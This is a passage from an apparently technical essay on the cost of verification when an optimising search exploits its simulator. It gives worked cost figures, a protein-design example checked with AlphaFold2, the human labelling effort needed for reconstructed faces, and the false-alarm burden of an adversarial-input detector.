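A simulator is no longer independent once the search optimises against it. Suppose a simulation costs $1 and a laboratory test $500, and 10 out of 100 candidates are good. If the simulator passes 90% of the good candidates and 10% of the bad ones, 18 go to the laboratory. The total cost is $9,100 for nine good candidates, or about $1,000 per good candidate, compared with $5,000 if every candidate goes straight to the laboratory. But if the search exploits the simulator so that 90% of bad candidates also pass, the cost rises to about $5,000 per good candidate, roughly the same as without the simulator.

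The protein experiment indicates how much computation a check can require. O³ needed about 29 AlphaFold2 evaluations for each design that passed with random seeds, and about 25 with selected seeds, including the 100 evaluations used to choose them. These designs would still need a check other than AlphaFold2, such as making the protein and measuring its structure, because the search had direct access to AlphaFold2's results.

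People can spot duplicated squares, extra fingers or changed digits, but they disagree about borderline images and may miss a faint adversarial pattern. In Ho and colleagues' study of reconstructed faces, each usable label required 5.6 human judgements on average because of such disagreement.

The amount of work also depends on how many candidates need checking. A designer can test a few finalists, but a defence such as invert-and-classify has to answer every input immediately. If a service handles a million valid inputs a day and its detector has a 5% false-alarm rate, people would have to review 50,000 legitimate inputs daily, in addition to any attacks. Rejecting flagged inputs automatically avoids that review but turns legitimate users away.

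A physical test measures the property itself, so a candidate cannot pass by exploiting an error in a model. The candidate can still fail later under conditions the test did not include, and an adversary who knows the test can aim for those conditions.
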